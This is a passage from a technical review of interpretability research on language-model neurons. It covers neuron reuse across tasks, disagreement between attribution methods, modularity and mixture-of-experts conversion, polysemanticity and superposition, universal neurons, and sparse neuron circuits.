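Reuse of 3.9% is higher than chance would produce, although the recurring neurons form a small part of each example's set. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the neurons share 10% of their members on average, but Reuse@50% is stricter because it requires the same neuron to appear in at least 500 of 1,000 sets. If every example selected neurons at random, each neuron would appear in about 100 sets, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Since 500 is 42 standard deviations above that average, reuse would be zero.

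The reported median reuse of 3.9% is probably somewhat too high. Dividing the sizes of the task sets, which the paper also reports, by the sizes of the examples' sets gives the same median, but this calculation is correct only if every neuron in a task's set appeared in every example's set. Most of them appeared in fewer than three-quarters of the examples' sets, since the task sets shrink by a factor of five to ten when P rises from 50% to 75%. By the formula, the median must be between about 2% and 3.9%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

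The cut-off has a larger effect. With only the top 1% of neurons selected for each example, the same division gives a median of about 9%. The most important neurons evidently recur more often than the rest. Many of the neurons in the top 10% probably have such small scores that their ranking changes easily from one example to the next.

High reuse is much easier to achieve with whole components than with individual neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are feedforward layers. The top 10% is 24 components, and on every task these were nearly all feedforward layers, so the sets for different examples could not differ much.

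### Damage to the task itself and to other tasks

Li and Subramani zeroed the neurons in each task's set and measured the effect on all six tasks. On average, ablating a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. For whole components, the difference was only 0.7 points, because the component sets for different tasks were largely the same. When they replaced neuron activations with their averages instead of zero, the difference for neurons was 36.1 points.

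They also ablated equally many random neurons from outside each task's set. On average, ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy further than ablating the random ones did, by about half of its original accuracy. The random neurons were matched in number but not in layer, so some of the damage could come from disturbing particularly sensitive layers. That wouldn't explain, however, why ablating one task's neurons harms the other tasks so much less.

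The name-completion task was an exception, because ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. In a typical prompt, Bilbo and Frodo speak before Bilbo gives something to someone, and the model has to answer "Frodo". Li and Subramani used features to investigate a similar result in Gemma 2 2B. Features are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts from the residual stream. Removing the features that recurred across examples again had no effect. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from example to example.

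### Disagreement between attribution methods

The 3.9% and 29.4-point figures come from EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, so it is less likely to miss a neuron whose gradient happens to be flat at one of them. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal computed by different rules. For example, RelP treats attention patterns as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend.

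The two methods gave similar overall results. With RelP, Reuse@50% was 4.5%, and a task's own neurons did 26.8 points more damage than those of other tasks. But the methods selected mostly different neurons. Their sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16, and the index exceeded 0.3 only for addition. This average is far above chance for sets of this size, but if the two sets are equally large, they share only about 28% of their neurons.

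Ablating either selection can hurt performance on the same task, so neither is a complete list of the neurons the task depends on. Some of the disagreement must be error in the estimates. The rest could reflect redundancy, where several groups of neurons carry the same information and each method ranks a different group first. Ablating only the neurons that one method selects and the other doesn't would help distinguish error from redundancy.

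Han and colleagues used only one method, so the exact neurons in their sets may be similarly uncertain. This problem affects their comparison between domains less, because random errors would usually lower the overlap within domains and make the difference harder to find. An error that affects all the tasks in a domain in the same way could still increase that overlap.

### How the two studies fit together

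Both studies found that unrelated tasks have largely different top neurons, and that ablating a task's own neurons, or those of a closely related task, does more harm than ablating those of an unrelated task. Their results seem to conflict on whether a task has a stable set of neurons. Han and colleagues found neurons stable enough to be shared by tasks in the same domain, while Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across the examples of even one task.

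Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose that ten neurons each support one possible last digit of a sum, and that each example depends only on the neuron for its own answer. Two addition tasks, one with digits and one with words, use all ten digits equally often:

- When scores are added up over each task, the same ten neurons come first in both. The Jaccard index between the tasks is 1.
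- Within each task, every neuron matters for only a tenth of the examples. None reaches the 50% threshold, so Reuse@50% is 0.

A pooled ranking, which adds up each neuron's scores across examples, can thus identify a group of neurons that a task depends on even if each example uses only a few of them. It can also rank a neuron with a very large effect on a few examples above one with a small effect on all of them, whereas Reuse@P counts only the number of examples for which a neuron is selected.

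Other differences between the studies could contribute. Han and colleagues used much larger models, selected the top 0.1% of neurons instead of the top 10%, and measured neurons only at the last token, whereas Li and Subramani summed scores over all positions in the prompt. Because the highest-ranked neurons recur more often, reuse might be much higher in Han and colleagues' top 0.1%. They could check this by selecting the top 0.1% for each example separately and counting how many of those neurons belong to the task's pooled set.

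## Whether neurons form modules

Two tasks can have almost entirely different sets of neurons even in a model without modules, because small random sets barely overlap. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether the neurons are organised, or how.

### Separability, specialisation and modularity

Two functions are separable if one can disturb either without much harm to the other. A single neuron is specialised if it serves one function or kind of input more than others. A whole layer or model is modular if its neurons divide into groups, with the neurons in each group working together and largely independently of other groups.

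A group of neurons counts as a module only if its neurons are active together on many inputs, different functions rely on different groups, and disturbing the group harms its own function most. The table applies the definitions to four made-up cases in which physics and law texts have low overlap.

| Case | Separable | Specialised | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone picks both sets at random | No | No | No |
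| Physics uses neurons {1,2,3} and law {4,5,6}, but history uses {1,4,7} and cookery {2,5,8} | Yes | No | No |
| Each neuron responds to one word, such as "electron" or "tort", and works alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The neurons of each subject are always active together and only for that subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, disturbing neurons 1 to 3 does not impair the model's handling of law, but two of these neurons are also used for other subjects, alongside different neurons each time. In the third, no two neurons are active on the same token, but the sets of neurons active across whole texts would still group them by shared vocabulary.

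Han and colleagues found that ablating neurons associated with one domain did far more damage within that domain than in others. Such ablations provide evidence about whether different functions use different groups of neurons and whether removing a group causes selective harm. They don't show whether the neurons in a group repeatedly activate together across inputs.

### Co-activation graphs and the score Q

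To study which neurons repeatedly activate together, researchers build a co-activation graph. Each neuron is a node, and the link between two neurons is weighted, for example by the number of tokens on which both are active. A module would appear as a set of nodes with heavy links to one another and light links to the rest.

The usual score for a division of a graph into groups is Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. Q is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance. If a group has a fraction a of all link ends, a random link has both ends in that group with probability a².

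Take two triangles joined by one link. The graph has seven links, and six of them are inside a triangle. Each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends, so the share expected by chance is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and

Q = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing them into three pairs, with the joining link inside the middle pair, gives only 0.08. An algorithm that searches for the highest Q would therefore choose the triangles.

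For links of different weights, the formula is

Q = (1/2W) Σ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W)

where the sum runs over all i and j in the same group, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of neuron i's links, and W is the total weight in the graph. A hot neuron has heavy links to nearly everything, which makes kᵢ large and raises the weight expected by chance. The subtraction thus does much the same job as a frequency-matched baseline.

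Activation patterns with the same sparsity and the same activation frequencies can differ in Q. If four inputs activate the neuron pairs {1,2}, {1,2}, {3,4} and {3,4}, the best division of the neurons has a Q of 0.5. If they instead activate {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}, no division has a Q above 0.

However, a positive Q doesn't prove that modules exist. Even in a large random graph, some division will by chance have more links inside its groups than expected, and the algorithm searches for that division. Q should therefore be compared with the best score for randomised graphs.

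Maximizing Q can also miss small groups. Merging two groups raises Q whenever more than K₁K₂/2W links connect them, where K₁ and K₂ are the groups' numbers of link ends. For the two triangles alone, this threshold is 49/14, or 3.5, so merging them would lower Q because only one link connects them. If the same triangles were part of a graph with 25 links in total, the threshold would be 49/50, and merging them would raise Q. Maximizing Q could therefore miss many small modules in a layer with thousands of neurons.

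Different groupings can also have nearly equal scores. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divided 133 of GPT-2's attention heads into communities ten times, each with a different random seed. The modularity score Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but the adjusted Rand index between the first division and the others averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

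A graph also depends on what counts as similarity between two neurons. For example, two neurons may both be active after plural nouns, but one raises the score of "are" and the other raises the score of "they". A graph based on the neurons' inputs would group them together, while one based on their effects would not.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They then divided each hidden layer of 64 units into groups by maximising Q, using eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream" measures, based on how units respond to inputs, such as the covariance of their activations. The other four were "downstream" measures, based on how units affect the network's output or its training loss.

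Upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did downstream measures. But the two types agreed little with each other, even for the same units in the same network, and training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that much isn't evidence of learned structure.

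Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the modularity score Q more than the other training methods they tried. They had predicted the opposite, since dropout should spread each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, and they concluded that units within a group had become near-copies of one another, which means that redundancy alone can produce a high Q.

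These networks are tiny and have no attention layers, so their scores don't carry over to language models. The distinction still applies to language models, because a co-activation graph is an upstream measure. It can identify neurons that respond to the same inputs without showing that they contribute to the same function.

### Splitting a trained layer into experts

If engineers can find groups of neurons that are active together and predict which groups a token will activate, they can skip the others, as a mixture-of-experts model does. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) converted ordinary T5 models into this form after training.

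"MoEfication: Transformer Feed-forward Layers are Mixtures of Experts" first divided each feedforward layer into experts of 32 neurons, which gives 128 experts in a layer of T5-Large. It used two methods to group the neurons. One clustered neurons with similar input weight vectors, assuming that they would be active on the same tokens. The other built a co-activation graph and divided it into equal parts with strong internal links. The weight of a link was the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all inputs.

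Reordering the neurons does not change the layer's output, because the output is a sum over neurons. A small network called a router reduces computation by estimating each expert's total activation from the layer's input and selecting the experts with the highest estimates. The layer then computes only the neurons in those experts.

The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance on tests of language understanding and question answering while using 10% to 30% of their feedforward parameters for each input. Splitting by co-activation worked best. When the models used a quarter of their feedforward parameters, they ran twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

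The grouping would not work this well unless the neurons' activity had some structure. If 3% of neurons were active on each token, independently of one another, 62% of the 32-neuron experts would contain at least one active neuron (1 − 0.97³²), so an exact computation would need most of the layer. Zhang and colleagues took their results to confirm that the models had learned functional partitions, but the experiment measured how well the groups predict activity rather than what the groups do.

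### Whether specialised neurons gather in the same experts

A follow-up with the same first author addressed function directly. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, defined 576 narrow functions, each a choice between two labels:

- 529 functions were about word senses, such as telling whether "bank" in a sentence refers to a river or to money.
- 39 were about facts, and required telling true statements of one relation from altered ones.
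- 8 came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

To score a neuron on one of these functions, they took its highest activation in each text and ranked the texts by that number. The score is the average precision of the ranking. Suppose four sentences are ranked river, money, river, money. The share of sentences so far that are about a river is 1 at the first river sentence and 2/3 at the second, so the score is the average of the two, or 0.83. If both river sentences were ranked first, the score would be 1.

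A neuron that responds to the word "water" would also rank the river sentences highly, so this score doesn't show that a neuron represents the sense of "bank".

Zhang and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in a layer for each function. Functions of the same type, such as two word-sense distinctions, shared more of these neurons than functions of different types. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. Some neurons ranked highly for both facts and tasks, so specialisation was not exclusive.

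They then asked whether the specialised neurons were concentrated in particular experts. They used MoEfication to group the neurons in each T5 layer into 16 experts, without changing the model's computation. For each expert, they counted how many of its neurons were specialised for each function and added up the counts over all functions of one type. They called an expert functional if the probability of a total this high under a random distribution was below 0.001. The table gives the share of experts that were functional.

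| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained model passed the test for word senses. The test treats the 529 word-sense functions as independent, but one neuron can score highly on many of them and be counted each time, so a few such neurons can make a random group look functional. The comparison with random groups is therefore more informative than the p-values. In that comparison, the effect is modest for word senses and much larger for facts and tasks. The functional experts for tasks held over three times as many specialised neurons as an even distribution would give them.

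Redundancy could explain part of the difference. Near-copies of a neuron are active on the same inputs, so MoEfication would put them in the same expert, and they would also have similar scores for every function. An expert full of near-copies would therefore pass the test even though its neurons would not be doing different parts of one task.

In the same comparison on Switch Transformer, which has separate experts from the start of training, 21.9% of the experts were functional for tasks, compared with 0.3% of random groups.

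### Disturbing the experts

To test whether the experts matter, Zhang and colleagues divided T5's layers more finely, into 96 experts each, and ranked the experts by their neurons' scores on four task datasets. They then added random noise to the activations of the top 10% of experts in the last four layers, or about 3% of all the model's experts. This lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing.

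They also disturbed equal numbers of neurons chosen for having the highest individual scores. Disturbing whole experts did more damage once more than 6% of the neurons in these layers were affected. They concluded that the neurons in an expert cooperate, because if only individual scores mattered, disturbing the highest-scoring neurons would have done more damage.

The damage also extended to five datasets that were not used in the ranking, which suggests that the experts support something common to many language tasks. But a module is defined by selective harm, so one would also need to show that disturbing the task experts leaves word senses and facts largely intact. A comparison with disturbing equally many non-functional experts would also help, because noise in any group of neurons that are usually active together might do more harm than scattered noise.

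The Switch Transformer experiment had a different design, restricting the last four layers to certain experts and then training the model further on each task. The average score was 73.2 with all experts available, 74.5 with only the functional experts and 72.8 with an equal number of non-functional ones. The order fits the hypothesis, but the model scored only 0.4 points lower without its functional experts than with all experts available. The extra training may have adapted the remaining experts to perform the missing functions.

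### Groups that settle before their neurons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and saved checkpoints. For each function, they ranked the neurons in a layer by score, ranked the experts by the average score of their neurons, and correlated the rankings between neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and about 75% for individual neurons. They concluded that the model first forms a coarse modular structure and then refines the functions of individual neurons.

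Averages fluctuate less than the numbers they summarise, so experts would settle sooner than neurons even if neurons were grouped arbitrarily. As a check, random groups settled more slowly than the real experts. But the averages of random groups probably differ little from one another, so small changes can reorder them. Groups of similar neurons have more widely spaced averages, so their order is more stable.

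A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints is also compatible with substantial change over a long run, because small changes can add up. For T5, the grouping came from the final checkpoint. Correlating each checkpoint's expert ranking with the final one would test more directly whether the structure was already in place at 15%.

### Universal and specialised neurons in gated models

The original MoEfication method works only for ReLU models. *ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for SwiGLU models that uses gate values. It measures how much a neuron's activation varies across tasks with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its per-task average activations divided by their mean. A neuron that averages 2 on each of four tasks has a coefficient of 0, while one with the same mean that averages 8 on one task and 0 on the other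 three has a coefficient of 1.73.

In the plotted middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons were highly active on every task. The other neurons' activation patterns were more alike for related tasks than for unrelated ones. Neurons in the first and last layers had mostly low coefficients, while the middle layers contained many specialised neurons. The measurements used only five examples per task, so a neuron that responds to a rare word could look specialised because the word happened to appear in one task's examples.

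ExpertWeaver puts the most active neurons of each layer into a shared expert that always runs. It clusters the others by their activation patterns and routes each token to some of the clusters. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks without further training. The middle column comes from a separate test in which Zhao and colleagues kept only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values for each token.

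| Model | All neurons | Half the neurons, chosen individually | Experts at 25% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 72.9 | 67.0 |

ExpertWeaver did better than the other structured methods in the comparison, so its groups capture some useful structure. But dropping a quarter of the layer's neurons in groups reduced performance far more than dropping half of them individually. The neurons that matter for a given token are evidently spread across groups. Some of the loss may come from the router, which chooses experts by comparing the token with each expert's average gate vector. Choosing experts by their actual activations would show how much of the loss is due to the router.

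After another 200 billion tokens of training, a sparser version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered to about 88% of the original's average score with a quarter of its feedforward neurons active. The experts could have acquired their specialisation during this extra training rather than inherited it from the original model.

### Co-activation without the hot neurons

If neurons formed clear modules, it should be possible to predict which neurons activate together. *PowerInfer-2* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs language models on smartphones. Reading neurons from a phone's storage is slow, and storing neurons that often activate together side by side would let the program read them together. The paper reports that the co-activation probability drops below 20% when the hot (frequently active) neurons are excluded, and the program stores the remaining cold neurons individually.

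At that rate, a program that loaded a neuron's partner along with it would load the partner unnecessarily at least four times out of five. Bundling had looked more promising than it was because hot neurons often activate alongside almost every other neuron.

The figure is weaker evidence against modules than against bundling. Xue and colleagues don't describe how they calculated it, and its meaning depends on how often the neurons are active. If two unrelated cold neurons are each active on 1% of tokens, one will be active on about 1% of the tokens that activate the other, so a co-activation probability of 15% would be 15 times chance. They also report 80% co-activation between the gate, up and down matrices, but this compares matching positions, which belong to the same neuron.

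*ReLU² Wins* measures co-activation more precisely. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues found the other neuron that most often activated with it and calculated the share of the first neuron's activations in which both were active. They averaged this share over all neurons in a layer and subtracted the average for all pairs. In models with 1.3 billion parameters and about 95% sparsity, the difference was about 0.2 for the ReLU variants and 0.1 for SwiGLU.

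With an average activation frequency of 5%, the gap would be around 0.95 if every neuron had a partner that was always active with it. A gap of 0.2 can arise even if all neurons are independent, because a hot neuron active on 25% of tokens will accompany every other neuron about 25% of the time. Still, both studies, which share two authors, are evidence against the layer being divided into groups of neurons that nearly always fire together.

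Low co-activation rates between pairs of neurons don't rule out overlapping groups. Suppose a neuron belongs to ten groups, is active equally often with each, and shares only one group with any other member. Each of those other members is then active only 10% of the time that the neuron is, even though every group always activates as a unit. Methods that assign each neuron to a single expert would miss this arrangement.

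### Whether an efficient partition shows functional modules

A partition can save computation without dividing the layer by function. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that activate independently, 100 of them on half of all tokens and the other 900 on 1%. An average token activates 50 neurons from the first group and nine from the second. Computing only the first group would use 10% of the layer and keep about 85% of the active neurons.

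The original MoEfication graph could group neurons simply because they activate often, since it uses total co-activation without subtracting the amount expected from each neuron's activation frequency. MoEfication could therefore succeed whether or not neurons form functional modules. A fairer test would compare its experts with random groups that have the same mix of activation frequencies. If the real experts still saved much more computation, their neurons would have to be related by something other than activation frequency.

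Conversely, a module may be useless for saving computation. Six neurons in six different layers could together carry out a specific function, but skipping them would save almost no computation.

### Small groups with a measured effect

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of this small kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method combines recurrence with effects on the output:

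1. For each of about ten million prompts, multiply every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next word. Keep the five neurons with the largest absolute products in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists far more often than their individual frequencies predict.
3. Divide the graph into communities at six levels of detail, since functions may involve groups of different sizes.
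4. Test the communities by ablation on new prompts.

The frequency correction in the second step prevents neurons that appear often from being linked to everything, but with this much data, even weak relationships are enough for a link. If two neurons each appeared in the lists for 1% of ten million prompts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, and about 1,250 times would be enough to link them. The ablations therefore provide most of the evidence.

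One community of neurons raises the probability that a word starting with a vowel will follow "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions. Four neurons that rank highly on many kinds of prompt stayed active in the last two tests.

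| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except the four general ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four general ones | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were nearly enough to reproduce the layers' contribution. Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. Removing any single member of the community also had little effect, which suggests that its members have similar functions and can substitute for one another.

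The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an". This is good evidence that it has one function, although removing it might also affect prompts on which it isn't sufficient. Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", copy a file name from earlier in the text, or help with addition and multiplication. Many contain fewer than ten neurons across two or three layers, and they often promote a particular word or common phrase. They are much narrower than modules for physics or law would be.

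The communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. The criterion is lenient, because a prompt counts if any community passes in any subset of its layers. On the other prompts, the model may rely on larger or less regular sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups because it records only five neurons per layer. Even when a community passes, the attention layers and all the other feedforward layers remain intact, so a pass accounts for only the contribution of the tested layers, not the whole prediction.

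## What neuron reuse means for interpreting single neurons

The neurons that make a vowel likely after "an" have a job that fits in one sentence. Many interpretability researchers would like to describe every neuron in a model this way, and sparse activity seems to make that easier. The argument has four steps:

1. Few neurons are active on any one token.
2. Each neuron is active on few tokens.
3. The tokens that activate a neuron have something in common that a person could name.
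4. The neuron's effect on the model's output fits that description.

If all four were true, one could explain a prediction by listing the active neurons and saying what each had detected.

The first step holds for ReLU models such as T5-Base but is much weaker for SwiGLU models. Keeping 30% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B for each token would still leave over 130,000 across its 36 layers.

The second step is a separate claim, which holds for most neurons in T5's first layer because each is active on fewer than a tenth of tokens.

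The third step is the weakest, because a neuron that fires rarely has fewer activations to explain but may still need several explanations. A neuron that is active on 0.1% of tokens is active 1,000 times in a million tokens, and 500 of those tokens could be colour words and the other 500 chess moves.

### Why unrelated inputs can share a neuron

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this account, a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so it represents some features as combinations of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations.

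Superposition works best when features are rare. If two unrelated features each occur on 1% of tokens, they occur together on only one token in 10,000, so a model can use the same neuron for both and seldom confuse them. The third step treats rarity as a sign of a single meaning, but rarity also makes it easier for features to share a neuron.

In the following made-up layer, two neurons represent three features.

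| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 |
| Chemical formula | 0 | 1 |
| Unclosed bracket in Python | 1 | 1 |

If the neurons' activations are n₁ and n₂, a later layer can detect a plural subject with max(0, n₁ − n₂), a formula with max(0, n₂ − n₁) and a bracket with max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1). Each expression is 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The expressions fail only when a plural subject and a formula occur together, because the activations are then the same as for a bracket.

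Overlap between two tasks' important neurons doesn't prove that the neurons do the same thing in both, even when ablations confirm the overlap. Suppose one task is choosing between "is" and "are", and the other is deciding whether to close a bracket. Changing "keys" to "key" changes only neuron 1, while removing the bracket changes both neurons. The tasks' sets of important neurons are {1} and {1, 2}, with a Jaccard index of 0.5, and ablating neuron 1 harms both tasks. But the tasks have no function in common, because neuron 1 indicates a plural in the first and is half of the code for a bracket in the second.

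*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found a similar arrangement in trained models. It split feedforward activations into features that each correspond to a group of neurons, and found that models add groups together to represent more specific concepts. The same neurons therefore contribute to several features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a case in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of text such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them represents red alone, but together they narrow down the meaning. A task about teddy bears could use the third neuron too, even if it had nothing to do with colour. It is harder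 to say whether the first neuron is polysemantic, because "transparent" is a colour setting in web design and the answer depends partly on how creatively one looks for a common theme.

### Neurons that detect particular words

Some neurons do pass the third step. Voita and colleagues searched the OPT models for neurons that detect particular tokens, using a strict rule:

1. Take the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
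2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Count the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

A detector therefore responds to its own tokens almost every time and to almost nothing else. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 detectors, all in the first half of the network. Most respond to variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. Each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't, and together the detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues found the same trends for sequences of two and three tokens.

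However, those 5,351 neurons are only about 0.2% of the model's 2.4 million. Other neurons are also simple, but they respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. A list of the words that activate such a neuron would make it look highly polysemantic.

The detectors also show why the fourth step needs its own test. For over 80% of them, the output vector points away from the tokens they detect, so these neurons help remove the current word from the residual stream while promoting words that could come next. Someone who inferred from the label "detects this word" that such a neuron makes the word more likely would have its effect backwards.

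### Neurons that recur across models

If training produces the same neuron every time, the neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, it found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, based on activations over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations it subtracted a baseline, which was the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. It called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

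Only 1.2% of neurons in GPT2-medium and 4.2% in GPT2-small were universal. Most of these universal neurons have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a single word, the previous token, or a grammatical feature such as negation, and others respond to medical text or places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

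Universal neurons also fire rarely. Their input to the activation function is usually negative and occasionally very high, whereas for most other neurons it is roughly normally distributed. This shows that readable neurons tend to be rarely active, which is the converse of the third step, but it doesn't show how many rarely active neurons are readable.

The study presents the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour. Recurrence rates alone can't establish this, because a neuron could be fully interpretable in one model but have no counterpart in another that splits the same pattern between two neurons. The study also notes that there is no principled threshold for universality.

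Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for shared neurons in Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match in the opposite model. They required no minimum correlation, so their counts aren't comparable with the GPT-2 percentages. Even so, they found very few matches in untrained networks.

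The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the proportion that are shared falls by about 60%. As models grew, the output vectors of shared neurons also became concentrated on fewer words, and their strongest activations shifted towards code and mathematics. The other neurons showed no such concentration at any model size.

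Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance and give the feature of rank r a weight wᵣ proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The score sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature from others. The network chooses the scores that maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best solution is

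sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 for all later ranks

These scores add up to roughly a constant times r₀^β. Since the total can't exceed κN, the cut-off rank r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons can isolate twice as many features, and the features it had already isolated become cleaner. Less important features stay mixed. The measured powers correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the model assumes that feature importance follows a power law, so it is only a possible explanation for the trend.

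### Circuits made of single neurons

Since most neurons are hard to interpret, many researchers study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A transcoder also learns a dictionary, but uses it to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, again with few features active at a time.

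*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared random autoencoder features with random feedforward neurons. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The features again scored significantly higher in an automated test of 100 of each, in which a language model wrote descriptions and then used them to predict activations. This is good evidence about the average neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour are equally hard to interpret, or whether tracing a behaviour takes more neurons than features.

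Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many of each it takes. By "sparse" they don't mean that neurons are rarely active. They count how many nodes a circuit needs, where a node is one neuron at one token position. Their task is subject-verb agreement, and m is the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one. They select the nodes with the highest attribution, replace all other nodes with their average activations, and calculate

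faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result with every node replaced. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit replaced and everything else left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose that m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every node replaced. A circuit that gives 3.8 by itself and leaves 0.2 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

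Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons at every token position, but about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and Arora and colleagues describe a circuit of about 100 as enough to control the choice of verb. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of a feedforward layer's output as its neurons, and circuits made of those entries were about 100 times as large. The result also depends on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but RelP closed the gap.

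A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Averaging over four sentence templates preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so, as with attribution patching, the 200 neurons are mainly those that distinguish singular from plural. They also may not all matter for every sentence, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across the examples of a task.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This shows that some important neurons are readable, but it provides little evidence about the other 234. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete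 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Neurons and learned features may differ less than the debate suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the layers those transcoders approximate.

In a gated layer, this first requires working out what input a neuron responds to. When the gate's dot product is large and positive, the activation is approximately (g·x)(u·x), which equals

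¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

Large positive activations therefore occur when x points along g + u, and large negative ones when it points along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative cases as two separate units with opposite output vectors. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

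Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary but between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. The results are more mixed when averaged over halves of the network with the 0.7 threshold. The table shows five of the 13 transcoders.

| Model | Share of the dictionary, second half | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
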